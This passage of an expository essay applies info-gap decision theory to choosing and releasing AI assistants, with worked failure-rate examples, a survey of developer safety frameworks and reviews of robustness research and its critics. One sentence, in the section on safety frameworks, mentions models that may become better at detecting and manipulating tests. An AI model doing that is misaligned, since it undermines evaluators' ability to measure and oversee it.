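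The evidence for 2% is fairly weak because the company is using an estimate of last year's traffic to guess next year's. The figure could be too cautious if nothing changes, and far too low if the company adds photographs.

Records of earlier launches would be better evidence. After each launch, staff could sort a random sample of requests into those that resemble something in the old suite and those that don't. If the unfamiliar share had stayed between 0.5% and 2% over six similar launches, 2% would be a reasonable choice for the seventh. These records would be less useful for a launch in a new country, where the company might do better to run a small trial first.

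Ben-Haim regards choosing how much robustness to require as a value judgement, like choosing a significance level, and thinks analysts can make it from experience without assigning probabilities. The choice should also depend on how severe the failures would be. A company might accept h of 1% for questions about storage but want much more protection for questions about children's doses.

A large allowance also rejects some good assistants. If users would otherwise rely on an older version that fails on 4% of familiar requests, rejecting a newer one that fails on 2.7% could leave them worse off, unless the older version handles unfamiliar requests better. Stricter thresholds for individual answers can similarly leave more questions unanswered. When Salem and colleagues used a method that controls errors in every difficulty group at once, the share of questions answered fell from 85% to 48%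 for Qwen and from 70% to 48% for Llama.

The company could avoid the cost of rejecting the assistant by showing that it usually recognises requests it can't handle. With c at 20%, the company could allow 35 failures in 1,000 tests when h is 2%, and 31 when h is 5%. The assistant failed 27, so it would pass in both cases. Evidence about how the assistant handles unfamiliar requests could therefore be more useful than thousands of extra tests on familiar ones. However, c is also an estimate and needs a margin for error.

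### What developers' safety frameworks require

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models publish frameworks that describe when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. These frameworks mostly cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which rarely have a reference distribution or a tolerated failure rate to put into the formula.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states its capability thresholds mainly in words. One threshold applies to AI systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It includes no numerical allowance for differences between tests and use. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations for the industry instead ask developers to make a strong argument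 that the risk is low.

Under the policy, Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if, among other possibilities, models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The fivefold limit is part of the capability's definition, not a margin for error in measuring it.

Not using a contamination formula for these risks is reasonable, since attackers deliberately look for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. For related reasons, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will keep meeting its own recommendations, citing attackers who continually adapt and models that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. But without a stated margin, an outsider can't tell how wrong the evaluations could be before the conclusion changes.

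Safeguards often have numerical thresholds. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous requests. As *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out, operators who deploy such classifiers at scale assume that future inputs will resemble those used for calibration. An allowance for shift would be easier to calculate for a classifier than for a capability threshold, because testers can measure how often the classifier misses dangerous requests from sources it has not seen.

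The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps developers of the most advanced models comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to describe and justify their criteria for judging a risk acceptable, and to explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence their decisions to proceed. Each developer therefore proposes its own threshold. In a template framework based on the code, METR (2025) lists "appropriate safety margins" among the features of a good evaluation, alongside external validity and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The list gives no size for the margins, so each developer has to choose one.

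Outside reviewers could challenge that choice. Anthropic (2026) reports that since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer could reasonably ask how much real use would have to differ from the tests before the developer's conclusion failed, and what evidence there is that the actual difference will be smaller than that.

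## Weighing robustness against opportunity when choosing a model

A model can also perform better in deployment than in testing. If an advertising campaign brought the medicines company thousands of simple questions about storing hay fever tablets, its assistant might fail less often than it did on the suite. Ben-Haim's measure of this possibility, opportuneness, is how far conditions must depart from the estimate before an unexpectedly good result can occur.

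### Defining opportuneness

A windfall, w, is a failure rate lower than the predicted one, so w < p < r. For quantities that should be small, such as failure rates, Ben-Haim defines opportuneness as

β̂(w) = min {h : the lowest failure rate in U(h) is at most w}.

β̂ is the smallest horizon of uncertainty at which at least one distribution produces the windfall, and it is infinite if no horizon is wide enough. Robustness, ĥ, is the largest horizon at which every distribution meets the requirement. A high ĥ is good but a high β̂ is bad, which is confusing given β̂'s name. Ben-Haim calls ĥ immunity to failure and β̂ immunity to windfall.

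Opportuneness is zero at the predicted failure rate because reaching that rate requires no deviation from the prediction. Ben-Haim (2000), in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that a more ambitious windfall always requires a wider horizon of uncertainty, just as a stricter requirement always has lower robustness.

Robustness and opportuneness have parallel definitions, but only robustness provides a guarantee. If a model's robustness is 10%, the requirement will hold as long as no more than 10% of requests are unfamiliar. An opportuneness of 10% does not ensure the windfall, which might never arrive even if half of all requests were unfamiliar.

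### A choice between two assistants

Suppose the company has two candidates, X and Y (the figures are again invented). X is the original assistant, with a nominal failure rate of 2.7%. Its testers know nothing about how it handles unfamiliar requests, so they allow for a failure rate of anywhere from 0% to 100% on them. Y combines a smaller model with a filter that refers unfamiliar requests to a pharmacist. Its nominal failure rate is 3.5%, and its testers believe it would fail on 3% to 20% of unfamiliar requests, because the filter would miss some.

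Robustness is (r − p)/(c − p), as before, where c is the highest share of unfamiliar requests that an assistant might get wrong. If b is the lowest share, then

β̂(w) = (p − w)/(p − b),

as long as w lies between b and p.

At the 5% requirement, X's robustness is still 2.4%, and Y's is 0.015/0.165, or 9.1%. For a windfall failure rate of 2%, X's opportuneness is 0.007/0.027, or 26%. Y cannot reach 2%, because it would fail on at least 3% of requests even if all of them were unfamiliar.

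The table shows the range of possible failure rates at the horizons that matter for this choice.

| Unfamiliar requests | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| 2.4% (X's robustness) | 2.6% to 5.0% | 3.5% to 3.9% |
| 9.1% (Y's robustness) | 2.5% to 11.5% | 3.5% to 5.0% |
| 25.9% (X's opportuneness) | 2.0% to 27.9% | 3.4% to 7.8% |

At the point where X's windfall becomes possible, X could also be failing on more than a quarter of all requests. To get the windfall, X would have to answer every unfamiliar request correctly, although it gets 2.7% of familiar ones wrong. That could happen if the unfamiliar requests were very easy, but the company has no particular reason to expect that.

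If the test results are right, choosing Y means about eight more failures in every 1,000 familiar requests. But if each assistant took 1,000 tests on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, roughly as large as the difference itself, so X may not be better on familiar requests. X failed under the rule that allows for 2% unfamiliar traffic, whereas Y, with 35 failures in 1,000 tests, would just pass because its c is only 20%.

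X's opportuneness also comes partly from the testers' ignorance. Suppose a trial showed that X fails on between 10% and 60% of unfamiliar requests. Its robustness would rise to 4.0%, making it safer to release, but a 2% failure rate would no longer be possible, so β̂ would go from 26% to infinity. Information that rules out some distributions without changing the estimate can never lower β̂, for the same reason that it can never lower ĥ. A company that valued a low β̂ for its own sake would therefore have a reason not to test its assistant on unfamiliar requests.

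### When the order reverses

Y is more robust than X at the 5% requirement, but not at every requirement. They are equally robust when r is 3.66%, where each can withstand about 1% unfamiliar traffic. At 4%, robustness is 1.3% for X and 3.0% for Y. At 3.5%, it is 0.8% for X and zero for Y, whose nominal failure rate already equals the limit. Info-gap analysts call this change in ranking a preference reversal.

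If the company expects about 2% of requests to be unfamiliar, neither assistant is robust enough at any requirement below 3.66%, so the company can't yet promise the public anything stricter than that with either of them. A stricter promise is therefore not a good reason to choose X, although a manager who preferred X could propose one to justify the choice and appear concerned about safety.

Ben-Haim finds the same pattern when he compares two investment portfolios. He calls a choice an innovation dilemma when one option has the better predicted result but is also more uncertain. In his example, the portfolios' robustness curves cross if and only if the choice between them is an innovation dilemma.

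Reversals can also affect the design of a monitoring system. Ben-Haim considers a town that measures biomass at several sites along a river and raises an alarm if any reading exceeds a trigger level. Biomass could rise between two sites, making the total too high even though every reading is acceptable. Adding sites shortens the gaps where this can happen, and lowering the trigger level reduces the amount of biomass that can go undetected at the sites themselves.

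Suppose the river is 10 km long and biomass density changes by at most an estimated 1 unit per kilometre. One design has six sites and a trigger of 2 units, and the other has 11 sites and a trigger of 2.3. According to Ben-Haim's formula, the first is more robust if the limit on total biomass is below 26 units, and the second if it is above. At a limit of 28, the first design can tolerate a 60% error in the estimated slope and the second 100%. At 25.5, the first can tolerate a 10% error and the second none. The designers therefore need to know the limit before they can tell which design is better.

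### Changes that improve both measures

Ben-Haim also describes a trade-off between robustness and opportunity, but some changes improve both. He calls the two measures sympathetic when a change improves both of them, and antagonistic when it improves one at the expense of the other. Because a high ĥ and a low β̂ are good, they are sympathetic with respect to a design variable q if

(∂ĥ/∂q) × (∂β̂/∂q) < 0.

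Answering familiar questions better improves both robustness and opportuneness. If the company cut X's nominal failure rate from 2.7% to 2.2%, X's robustness would rise from 2.4% to 2.9%, and its opportuneness for a 2% windfall would improve from 26% to 9% (lower is better).

Making a model more cautious can improve its robustness but worsen its opportuneness. Suppose the company makes X give a stock answer whenever it is unsure. The stock answer is usually acceptable, but wrong for a few requests that X would otherwise answer correctly. If this narrows X's possible failure rate on unfamiliar requests from 0–100% to 1–50%, robustness doubles to 4.9%, but opportuneness worsens to 41%. If the company could prevent the worst failures without spoiling any good answers, robustness would improve and opportuneness would stay the same.

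The conflict is complete in one of Ben-Haim's investment examples, where every asset has the same predicted return. An investor can change only the spread of possible returns, and both measures are inversely proportional to it:

ĥ = (predicted return − required return)/spread

β̂ = (windfall return − predicted return)/spread.

Halving the spread doubles robustness, but it also doubles the surprise needed for a windfall.

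Extra robustness can sharply reduce opportunity. In his 2000 paper, Ben-Haim imagines a manufacturer who knows the selling price of a product but not its exact cost, where the possible error in total cost grows with the number of items made. The most robust way to secure a small profit is a short production run. With the constants Ben-Haim uses, halving the required profit from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the highest achievable robustness by half. But the shorter run makes β̂ for a profit of 2 eleven times as large, because the manufacturer has fewer items on which to benefit from a low cost.

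When engineers can adjust a design gradually, they will usually find that some changes trade robustness against opportunity and others improve both. The most robust version of a vibrating beam, for instance, is rarely also the most opportune. Between those two versions, any change that improves one measure worsens the other. Outside that range, changes that move the design towards it improve both, so engineers should look for these before accepting a trade-off.

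### Aircraft panels and ball bearings

In *Robust Reliability of Neural Networks Using Information-Gap Models*, Worden, Pierce and Manson (2006) apply these ideas to small neural networks that detect damage in an aircraft wing. They took off one of the wing's nine removable panels at a time to imitate damage, measured the wing's vibrations and trained 100 networks to identify the missing panel. They then replaced each input with an interval containing every value within a set distance of the measured one.

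In the worst case, a network got credit only if the correct panel was the only possible answer for the whole interval. The table gives the highest and lowest worst-case scores among the 100 networks at several interval sizes.

| Interval size | Best network | Its score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact data) | No. 71 | 93.6% | 87.7% |
| 0.002 | No. 10 | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| 0.010 | No. 74 | 84.8% | 67.7% |
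| 0.035 | No. 93 | 57.4% | 13.5% |
| 0.100 | No. 21 | 9.8% | 0% |

The network that scored best on exact data lost its lead as soon as the inputs became slightly uncertain. This is weak evidence on its own, because the lead was small. The network that Worden and colleagues had chosen with separate validation data scored 92.9%, only four fewer correct answers out of 594. The spread in the networks' scores is more informative. It grew from 6 points on exact data to 44 points at an interval size of 0.035, so networks with similar test scores differed greatly in robustness.

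A journal article by Pierce, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2006), *Evaluation of neural network robust reliability using information-gap theory*, reaches the same conclusion about the best network. It applies the method to the wing, to artificial data with two variables and to a database of breast cancer cases.

In *Robust evaluation of time series classification algorithms for structural health monitoring*, Harvey, Worden and Todd (2014) compared classifiers that use vibrations to identify whether a ball bearing is healthy or has one of two faults. An automated search generated 9.5 million candidates, and they examined the 100 that scored best on the training data. They allowed every reading in a recording to be wrong by up to a fraction α of the standard deviation of the test data.

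The top scorer, solution A, was also the most accurate on separate test data, but its worst-case accuracy fell to 0% when α was 0.014. At the same α, solution B's fell only from 91.8% to 85.5%. B was the most robust of the 100 candidates for required accuracies from 60% to 89%, but a different candidate was more robust at 50% and another at 90%. B also had the worst opportuneness of the group, while A's was good.

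The difference came mainly from how the two classifiers summarised a recording. Both of A's measures end by adding values from many readings, so small errors can accumulate. B's measures end by sorting values and picking one, such as the smallest. If every value in a list is wrong by at most h, the smallest is also wrong by at most h.

If each of the 540 readings in a recording can be wrong by up to 0.014 standard deviations, their sum can be wrong by up to 7.6, but only if all the errors have the same sign. If the errors were independent and equally likely to take any value within the limit, the typical error in the sum would be about 0.19, a fortieth as large. The worst case could be realistic if a faulty sensor shifted every reading the same way, but it greatly exaggerates the effect of random noise.

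Harvey and colleagues collected all their data at a single shaft speed, so they did not test whether B handles changing conditions better than A. They chose the robustness measure because it should predict performance in use better than test accuracy does, which is plausible but still needs that test.

A simulation in *Epistemic Compression* (2026) offers another reason a high-scoring model may be fragile. Models that included more misleading signals were less robust when those signals' relationship to the right answer was unstable. But the simulation defines a model's capacity by how many of these signals it includes, so it does not show that larger models are less robust in general.

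### Why interval bounds are loose

Both experiments used interval arithmetic, which applies each step of a calculation to ranges instead of single numbers. The basic rules are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

To pass an interval through a neural network, testers multiply it by each weight, swapping the ends if the weight is negative, and add up the results. If the next step is a function that always rises, they apply it to both ends. They repeat this for every layer. The final intervals show which answers are possible, so testers don't have to try every combination of inputs.

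Interval arithmetic gives bounds that always contain the true range, but they can be much too wide because it treats quantities as independent even when they depend on the same input. Suppose x is between 0.9 and 1.1, and a network calculates 3x − 2x. The result equals x, so its true range is also 0.9 to 1.1. Interval arithmetic gives [2.7, 3.3] − [1.8, 2.2], which is [0.5, 1.5], a range five times as wide. Each further layer can add to the excess width.

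Solution A is especially prone to this problem. One of its measures is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring values. Every value except the first and last appears in two differences, and interval arithmetic may treat it as high in one and low in the other. Harvey and colleagues also let A's two measures vary independently, although both come from the same recording. The resulting rectangle of possible values can extend into the wrong class at a corner that no real recording could reach.

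The two headline figures are therefore not equally reliable. B's 85.5% is a guarantee for those test recordings, as long as the errors stay within the limit. A's 0% means only that the method could not guarantee any correct answers, so A's true worst case may be better. Loose bounds also inflate A's opportuneness, because a range wider than necessary is more likely to include the right answer by accident.

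Testers could reduce this bias by searching for actual errors that make A fail. The 0% would be roughly accurate if they found some for nearly every recording, but A might deserve a better rank if they found few.

### Applying the method to large models

These classifiers are tiny compared with large language models, which have billions of adjustable numbers. Each network in the wing experiment had 85, with nine inputs, four hidden units and nine outputs. The experiments also covered only limited errors in the inputs. They did not include a new kind of damage, such as the loss of a tenth panel, which the networks would have had to label as one of the original nine.

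As of October 2026, no info-gap study of a large language model appears to have been published. Engineers still use the method on other problems. For example, *An Info-gap Framework for Comparing Epistemic Uncertainty Models* (Ajenjo, 2021) plots robustness and opportuneness curves for two simple problems in structural reliability.

Computation time is one obstacle to certifying robustness. Machine-learning researchers use interval bound propagation, a version of interval arithmetic, to certify that small changes to an input can't alter a classifier's answer. According to AIhub's *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023), certifying even small networks typically took several seconds. Larger networks also have more layers in which the bounds can widen, so a guarantee for a very large model could easily be too weak to use.

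Text causes a more basic difficulty, because a word can't be wrong by 0.014. Testers could put intervals around the numbers that represent each word inside the model, but most points in those intervals would correspond to no word at all. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) works with discrete changes to text instead. It defines adversarial robustness as

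1 − the highest risk under any permitted attack.

This is a worst-case calculation like Ben-Haim's, but it fixes the set of attacks in advance. It gives a level of risk but no horizon to show how much the attacks could grow before the model failed. It also has no counterpart to opportuneness.

The comparison of X and Y avoids both obstacles because it uses only each assistant's failure rates, not its internal workings. A company could apply it to a model of any size. But the company would have to justify b and c from tests, whereas interval arithmetic derives its limits from the network itself.

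### When a windfall should count

Only robustness should decide whether a model meets a safety limit. A possible 2% failure rate does not help users if the actual rate is 12%. A windfall is possible if even one input distribution in the set is favourable, and that is far too little evidence to offset a possible harm.

A Chinese-language review of neural networks in engineering, *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性* by Jin Long and colleagues (2026), similarly puts safety ahead of maximum accuracy in safety-critical systems. If a self-driving car meets a blizzard beyond its abilities, it should find a safe place to stop instead of trying to drive better in the snow. Y's referrals to a pharmacist follow the same principle.

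The company may also want to limit referrals. When a design has to meet several requirements, Ben-Haim suggests taking the lowest of its robustness values as the overall figure. Suppose Y refers 6% of familiar requests, might refer every unfamiliar one and must not refer more than 12% of all requests. It is sure to stay within that limit only if unfamiliar requests make up no more than 0.06/0.94, or 6.4%, of traffic. Y's overall robustness therefore falls from 9.1% to 6.4%, still well above X's 2.4%.

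Opportuneness is more useful for choosing between models that are already safe enough. If the company required robustness of only 1%, both assistants would qualify with some margin, and it could reasonably prefer X for its lower failure rate and its chance of doing better still. If it required 5%, X would not qualify, however well it might do. As with the allowance for shift, the company should set the robustness it requires before it considers possible windfalls.

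It also matters who gains and who bears the risk. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009), a critic's collection, quotes the abstract of a study that uses both measures to compare treatments for high cholesterol. A patient who chooses a less certain treatment, hoping for an unusually good result, accepts both the possible benefit and the possible harm. The medicines company would make that choice for thousands of strangers, some of them children, while keeping much of the commercial gain.

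When no candidate meets the requirement, the company should release none of them rather than rely on a lucky change in its users. Suppose a regulator set the limit at 2%, which both assistants would exceed on familiar requests alone. X could meet the limit only if at least 26% of its traffic were unfamiliar and it handled those requests almost perfectly, while Y could not meet it at all. That would be some reason to pick X if the company had to choose one, but it can decline to release either.

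A supervised trial is the best way to pursue X's potential. If pharmacists checked every answer before users saw it, X's mistakes would take up staff time but would be much less likely to harm anyone. The company would also learn how often X fails on requests its testers had not foreseen. If X got nearly all of them right, the testers could justify a much lower c for similar requests, and X might then qualify for release on robustness alone.

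## Objections to info-gap analysis and the rival decision rules

At the 5% requirement, assistant Y's robustness is 9.1% and assistant X's is 2.4%, both measured as distances from last year's mix of requests. Critics of info-gap analysis argue that last year's mix is a poor starting point when next year's could be very different. Several other decision rules could be used to choose between the two assistants.

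### Starting from a poor estimate

Moshe Sniedovich of the University of Melbourne has campaigned against info-gap analysis since 2006. In *Fooled by local robustness* (2012), he classes its robustness measure as a radius of stability, the size of the largest region around an estimate within which requirements are still met. He considers such measures "utterly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty, where the range of possibilities is vast and nobody can say which are more likely. He uses the term "voodoo decision theory" because, as he argues on his web page *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, advocates recommend the method even when the estimate may be a wild guess, although every result depends on that estimate.

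Info-gap analysis can favor an option that fails across most of the range of possible values. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best estimate is 50. Option A works only from 40 to 60, while option B works everywhere except between 55 and 56. A's robustness is 10 and B's is 5, so an info-gap analyst would choose A, even though B works across 99% of the range and A across only 20%.

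Changes in the mix of requests can't produce a gap like B's. If each stratum's failure rate stays fixed, the overall rate changes linearly as the mix moves away from the reference in any one direction, so once it passes 5%, it stays above it. But an assistant could still fail after a small move in one direction and be safe in all the others, and its robustness would reflect only the dangerous direction.

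In answers to common questions, Ben-Haim (2010) denies that the analysis is local. He points out that the sets in an info-gap model usually grow without limit, and that analysts calculate how wrong the estimate could be before the decision stops giving an acceptable result, rather than assuming the estimate is right. He is right about the sets, but the robustness figure depends only on those up to the first failure. Two options with equal robustness could behave very differently beyond that point.

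Suppose the true mix were 50% routine questions, 25% drug interactions, 15% children's doses and 10% other languages. X would fail on 5.0% of familiar requests instead of 2.7%, and its robustness would be zero instead of 2.4%. The original figure would still be correct, because the contamination model reaches this mix only at a horizon of 29%, far beyond the 2.4% that X was sure to withstand. But a manager who took 2.4% as protection against a badly wrong estimate would be misled.

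Sniedovich also objects that the theory prescribes no sensitivity analysis for the estimate. The company can easily do one by repeating the calculation from several starting mixes. Suppose Y fails on 2% of routine questions, 5% of interaction questions and 11% of requests in each of the other two strata, which gives its nominal rate of 3.5%. The table lists the strata's shares in the usual order.

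| Starting mix | X's failure rate | X's robustness | Y's failure rate | Y's robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 8, 2 (last year) | 2.7% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
| 60, 22, 12, 6 | 3.9% | 1.2% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| 57, 16, 7, 20 (new region) | 5.9% | 0 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 50, 25, 15, 10 | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% | 0 |

Y is at least as robust as X from all four starting points, so the choice between them doesn't depend much on the estimate. But the estimate does affect whether the company should release either one, because neither has any margin in the last row.

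### Is info-gap a form of maximin?

Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, selects the option with the best worst case. Sniedovich argues in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* that info-gap's robustness model is a simple instance of maximin, and he disputes its advocates' description of info-gap as a radically new theory.

The mathematics supports him. Suppose the company picks a horizon h, and an opponent then picks any distribution in U(h). The company scores h if the assistant meets its requirement and zero if it doesn't. The highest score the company can guarantee is ĥ, so maximizing robustness is a maximin problem.

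Ben-Haim (2016), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, accepts that an observer can always describe a robust-satisficing choice as maximin by assuming a suitable horizon, but replies that the two rules start from different information. Maximin requires the company to decide how large a shift to consider, while robust-satisficing requires it to decide what result is acceptable, which law or contract may already set. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* similarly argues that info-gap suits policymaking because preferences about outcomes drive the analysis.

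The two rules can therefore lead to different choices. Suppose the company expects 2% of requests to be unfamiliar. The worst-case failure rate is 4.6% for X and 3.8% for Y, so maximin favours Y. But if the failure rate must be no more than 3.5%, X is more robust, so robust-satisficing favours X.

Ben-Haim would defend choosing X even if the company were sure of the 2%, because X meets the requirement under a wider range of conditions. This makes sense when every failure to meet the requirement is equally bad, as for an animal that will starve whether it falls short by one calorie or by 50. But a failure rate of 4.6% harms more patients than one of 3.8%, so maximin is the better rule for the company here.

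Ben-Haim also says that info-gap can't be a worst-case analysis because nobody knows the worst case. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, which applies the method to medical tests, stresses that its estimate of the error in a disease's prevalence is a rough guide, not an upper limit. This is a good reason not to invent a limit, but a share of traffic can't exceed 100%. If every request were unfamiliar, X could fail on all of them and Y on 20%, so the company could apply maximin without guessing the largest shift.

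The close relationship also has a practical benefit. As Ben-Haim notes, analysts can often use existing maximin algorithms to calculate robustness.

### Units and plausibility

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology. They shared Sniedovich's concerns about poor estimates and local analysis, and also criticized arbitrary choices in how analysts set up the error model. They found that ecologists used the method almost exclusively for uncertain parameters. Most ignored the possibility that their model had the wrong structure or that its parameters depended on each other.

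The choice of error model can change which assistant looks more robust. If only the mix of the four strata can change, Y is slightly more robust than X under the uniform model, which measures changes in percentage points (10.0 points against 9.2). Under the fractional-error model, X is more robust (135% against 100%), because rare strata stay fairly rare and X performs worst on the rarest one. Testers therefore need to justify their choice of units.

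Hayes and colleagues also object to the "ad hoc introduction of notions of plausibility". *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* quotes Ben-Haim and a co-author acknowledging that an info-gap model contains no measure of probability, plausibility or belief. So to decide whether Y's 9.1% is enough, the company has to judge whether a larger unfamiliar share is plausible, and the theory provides no basis for this judgement.

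Ben-Haim's answer, that choosing how much robustness to require is a value judgement, is only partly right. The choice depends on how much harm the company is willing to risk, which is a value judgement, but also on how many users will send photographs, which is a factual question. The company should record its evidence about how many will do so next to the robustness figure, so that others can challenge it.

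### When robustness ranks options as probability would

In a lecture abstract in *Info-Gaps Methods for Decision Support*, Ben-Haim (2007) cites theorems that a robust-satisficing decision is more likely to survive than one that optimizes the best available model. If this were always true, the company could choose the assistant most likely to meet its requirement without knowing any probabilities. Ben-Haim's later paper gives the conditions under which it is true.

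A more robust option isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. If each option works under some conditions where the other fails, either could have the better chance of success.

The most useful theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the result depends on a single uncertain number, q, and always gets worse as q rises. Option i then meets the requirement as long as q is at most some limit qᵢ. The theorem also assumes that neither the uncertainty model nor the probability distribution of q depends on the company's choice, and it has some technical conditions, such as that the sets grow without sudden jumps. Under these assumptions, the option with the higher limit is more robust and at least as likely to succeed. Ben-Haim states that it is strictly more likely to succeed, but that also requires a nonzero probability that q lies between the two limits.

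For the medicines company, q could be the share of unfamiliar requests. If X fails on all of these and Y fails on exactly 20%, X meets the 5% requirement when q is at most 2.4%, and Y meets it when q is at most 9.1%. Y is therefore at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the probabilities of different values of q. This would not follow if the choice between X and Y affected q, for instance if Y's frequent referrals discouraged people from asking unusual questions.

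The theorem also does not apply if X's failure rate on unfamiliar requests is uncertain. Suppose 10% of requests are unfamiliar and Y fails on 20% of them. X has a 90% chance of failing on only 5% of unfamiliar requests and a 10% chance of failing on all of them. Y's robustness is almost four times as high as X's, even though X has a 90% chance of meeting the requirement, with a failure rate of 2.9%, and Y is certain to miss it, with a failure rate of 5.15%.

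Ben-Haim's more general theorem treats a complicated result, such as the overall failure rate, as the single uncertain number. The uncertainty model and the probabilities may then differ between options, but they must be "coherent". When the result gets worse as q rises, this means that the same option, i, satisfies both of these conditions:

Pᵢ(qᵢ) > Pⱼ(qⱼ)

qᵢ − q*ᵢ(h) > qⱼ − q*ⱼ(h), at h = ĥᵢ and at h = ĥⱼ.

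Here Pᵢ(qᵢ) is the chance that q stays within option i's limit, and q*ᵢ(h) is the largest q in option i's uncertainty set. Ben-Haim proves that ranking the two options by robustness gives the same order as ranking them by probability if and only if coherence holds.

This result is less helpful than it seems. The first condition is that option i is more likely to succeed, and Ben-Haim's lemmas imply that the second holds exactly when option i is more robust. Coherence therefore means that the two rankings agree, which is what the company wanted to find out.

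A third, more practical theorem applies when the options' results have distributions of the same shape, apart from differences in centre and spread. Suppose X's failure rate in deployment is centred on 2.7% with a typical error of 1.5 points, and Y's is centred on 3.5% with a typical error of 0.5 points. The 5% limit is about 1.5 typical errors above X's centre and three above Y's, so Y is more likely to meet it if both distributions have the same shape, such as normal. But the company would need records of earlier launches to estimate those centres and errors, so the theorem reduces the need for statistical evidence without removing it.

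Ben-Haim suggests that people and animals can arrive at coherent models by trial and error, because those with better models survive more often. A company that launches one assistant a year would learn slowly this way, and its users would suffer from its mistakes. Ben-Haim acknowledges that the conditions under which greater robustness means a greater chance of success may not hold in practice. The company should therefore claim this link only when it can show that the conditions hold.

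### Maximin, regret and a prior

Suppose the company considers two scenarios, one with no unfamiliar requests and one where they make up 10% of traffic. It also assumes the worst about both assistants, so X fails on all unfamiliar requests and Y on 20%. An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option there.

| Assistant | Failure rate with no unfamiliar requests | Failure rate with 10% unfamiliar | Largest regret |
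|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.7% | 12.4% | 7.3 points |
| Y | 3.5% | 5.15% | 0.8 points |

Maximin favours Y because 5.15% is lower than 12.4%. Minimax regret, which recommends the option with the smallest largest regret, also favours Y.

The two rules can disagree when the possible shift is small. If unfamiliar requests could make up at most 1.5% of traffic, the worst-case failure rate would be 4.2% for X and 3.7% for Y, so maximin would still favour Y. But X's largest regret would be only 0.4 percentage points, against 0.8 for Y, so minimax regret would favour X. The rules disagree because X's better performance on familiar requests counts under minimax regret but not under maximin.

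A Bayesian would assign a probability to each scenario and might choose the assistant with the lower expected failure rate. If the 10% scenario has probability π, the expected rates are

X: 2.7% + 9.73π points

Y: 3.5% + 1.65π points.

These are equal when π is 9.9%. A company that thought the 10% scenario had a one-in-20 chance would therefore choose X, because its expected failure rate would be 3.2%, compared with 3.6% for Y. The case for X is stronger if the company doesn't assume the worst about either assistant. If it expected X to fail on half of unfamiliar requests and Y on 11.5%, the midpoints of their ranges, it would prefer X unless π were above about 20%.

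The prior also has to match the company's aim. X and Y both meet the 5% requirement in the first scenario and miss it in the second, so they have the same chance of success if only meeting the requirement matters. If the company cares about the number of bad answers, Y's narrow miss is much better than X's large one.

The main objection to a prior is that the company may have little basis for choosing π. But to use the calculation, it only has to decide whether π is above or below about 10%, and its records of earlier launches could help with that.

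Another response is to consider every possible value of π. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes the domain criterion, which gives all probability assignments equal weight and selects the option that is best under the most of them. Y is best whenever π is above 9.9%, which covers about 90% of the possible values, so this rule selects Y. However, giving every value of π equal weight is itself an assumption about probability.

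### Searching many scenarios

Robust decision making (RDM), developed at the RAND Corporation, uses computer simulations to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Analysts choose plans to compare, model how they would work, and run the model under many combinations of assumptions. They then look for the factors that separate success from failure.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of both. A search algorithm selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent a much larger range. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five factors that mattered most and measured each policy's regret. They found that the combined policy could work better than taxes alone if people had different preferences and either the technology became cheaper with scale or people could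 learn about it by using it. Finally, they searched the full range for counterexamples, which could lead to a new policy and another round of analysis.

The medicines company could do this on a much smaller scale. Its testers could combine each whole-number percentage of unfamiliar requests, from 0% to 10%, with 11 evenly spaced failure rates on those requests, from 0% to 100% for X and from 3% to 20% for Y. Of the 121 scenarios for each assistant, X would miss the 5% requirement in 49 and Y in one.

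It is more useful to know which scenarios make X miss the requirement than how many do. X misses it only when at least 3% of requests are unfamiliar and X fails on at least 30% of those. The company could therefore run a trial to measure X's failure rate on unfamiliar requests, or add a filter and test the new version.

The proportion of scenarios in which X misses the requirement depends on which scenarios the testers include, so 49 out of 121 does not mean a 40% chance of failure. If the testers had stopped at an unfamiliar share of 5%, X would have missed the requirement in 13 of 66 scenarios, or 20%, with no change in X or its users. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar concern about whether this kind of robustness depends on hidden probabilities. They note that a related rule, which counts acceptable outcomes, is equivalent to treating every outcome as equally likely and considering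 only whether it is acceptable.

They also point out that RDM's developers define a robust strategy as one with small regret across many plausible futures, but don't say how small the regret must be. In 2020 they considered the methods too new to have a suitable track record, so there was little evidence that people who used RDM made better decisions.

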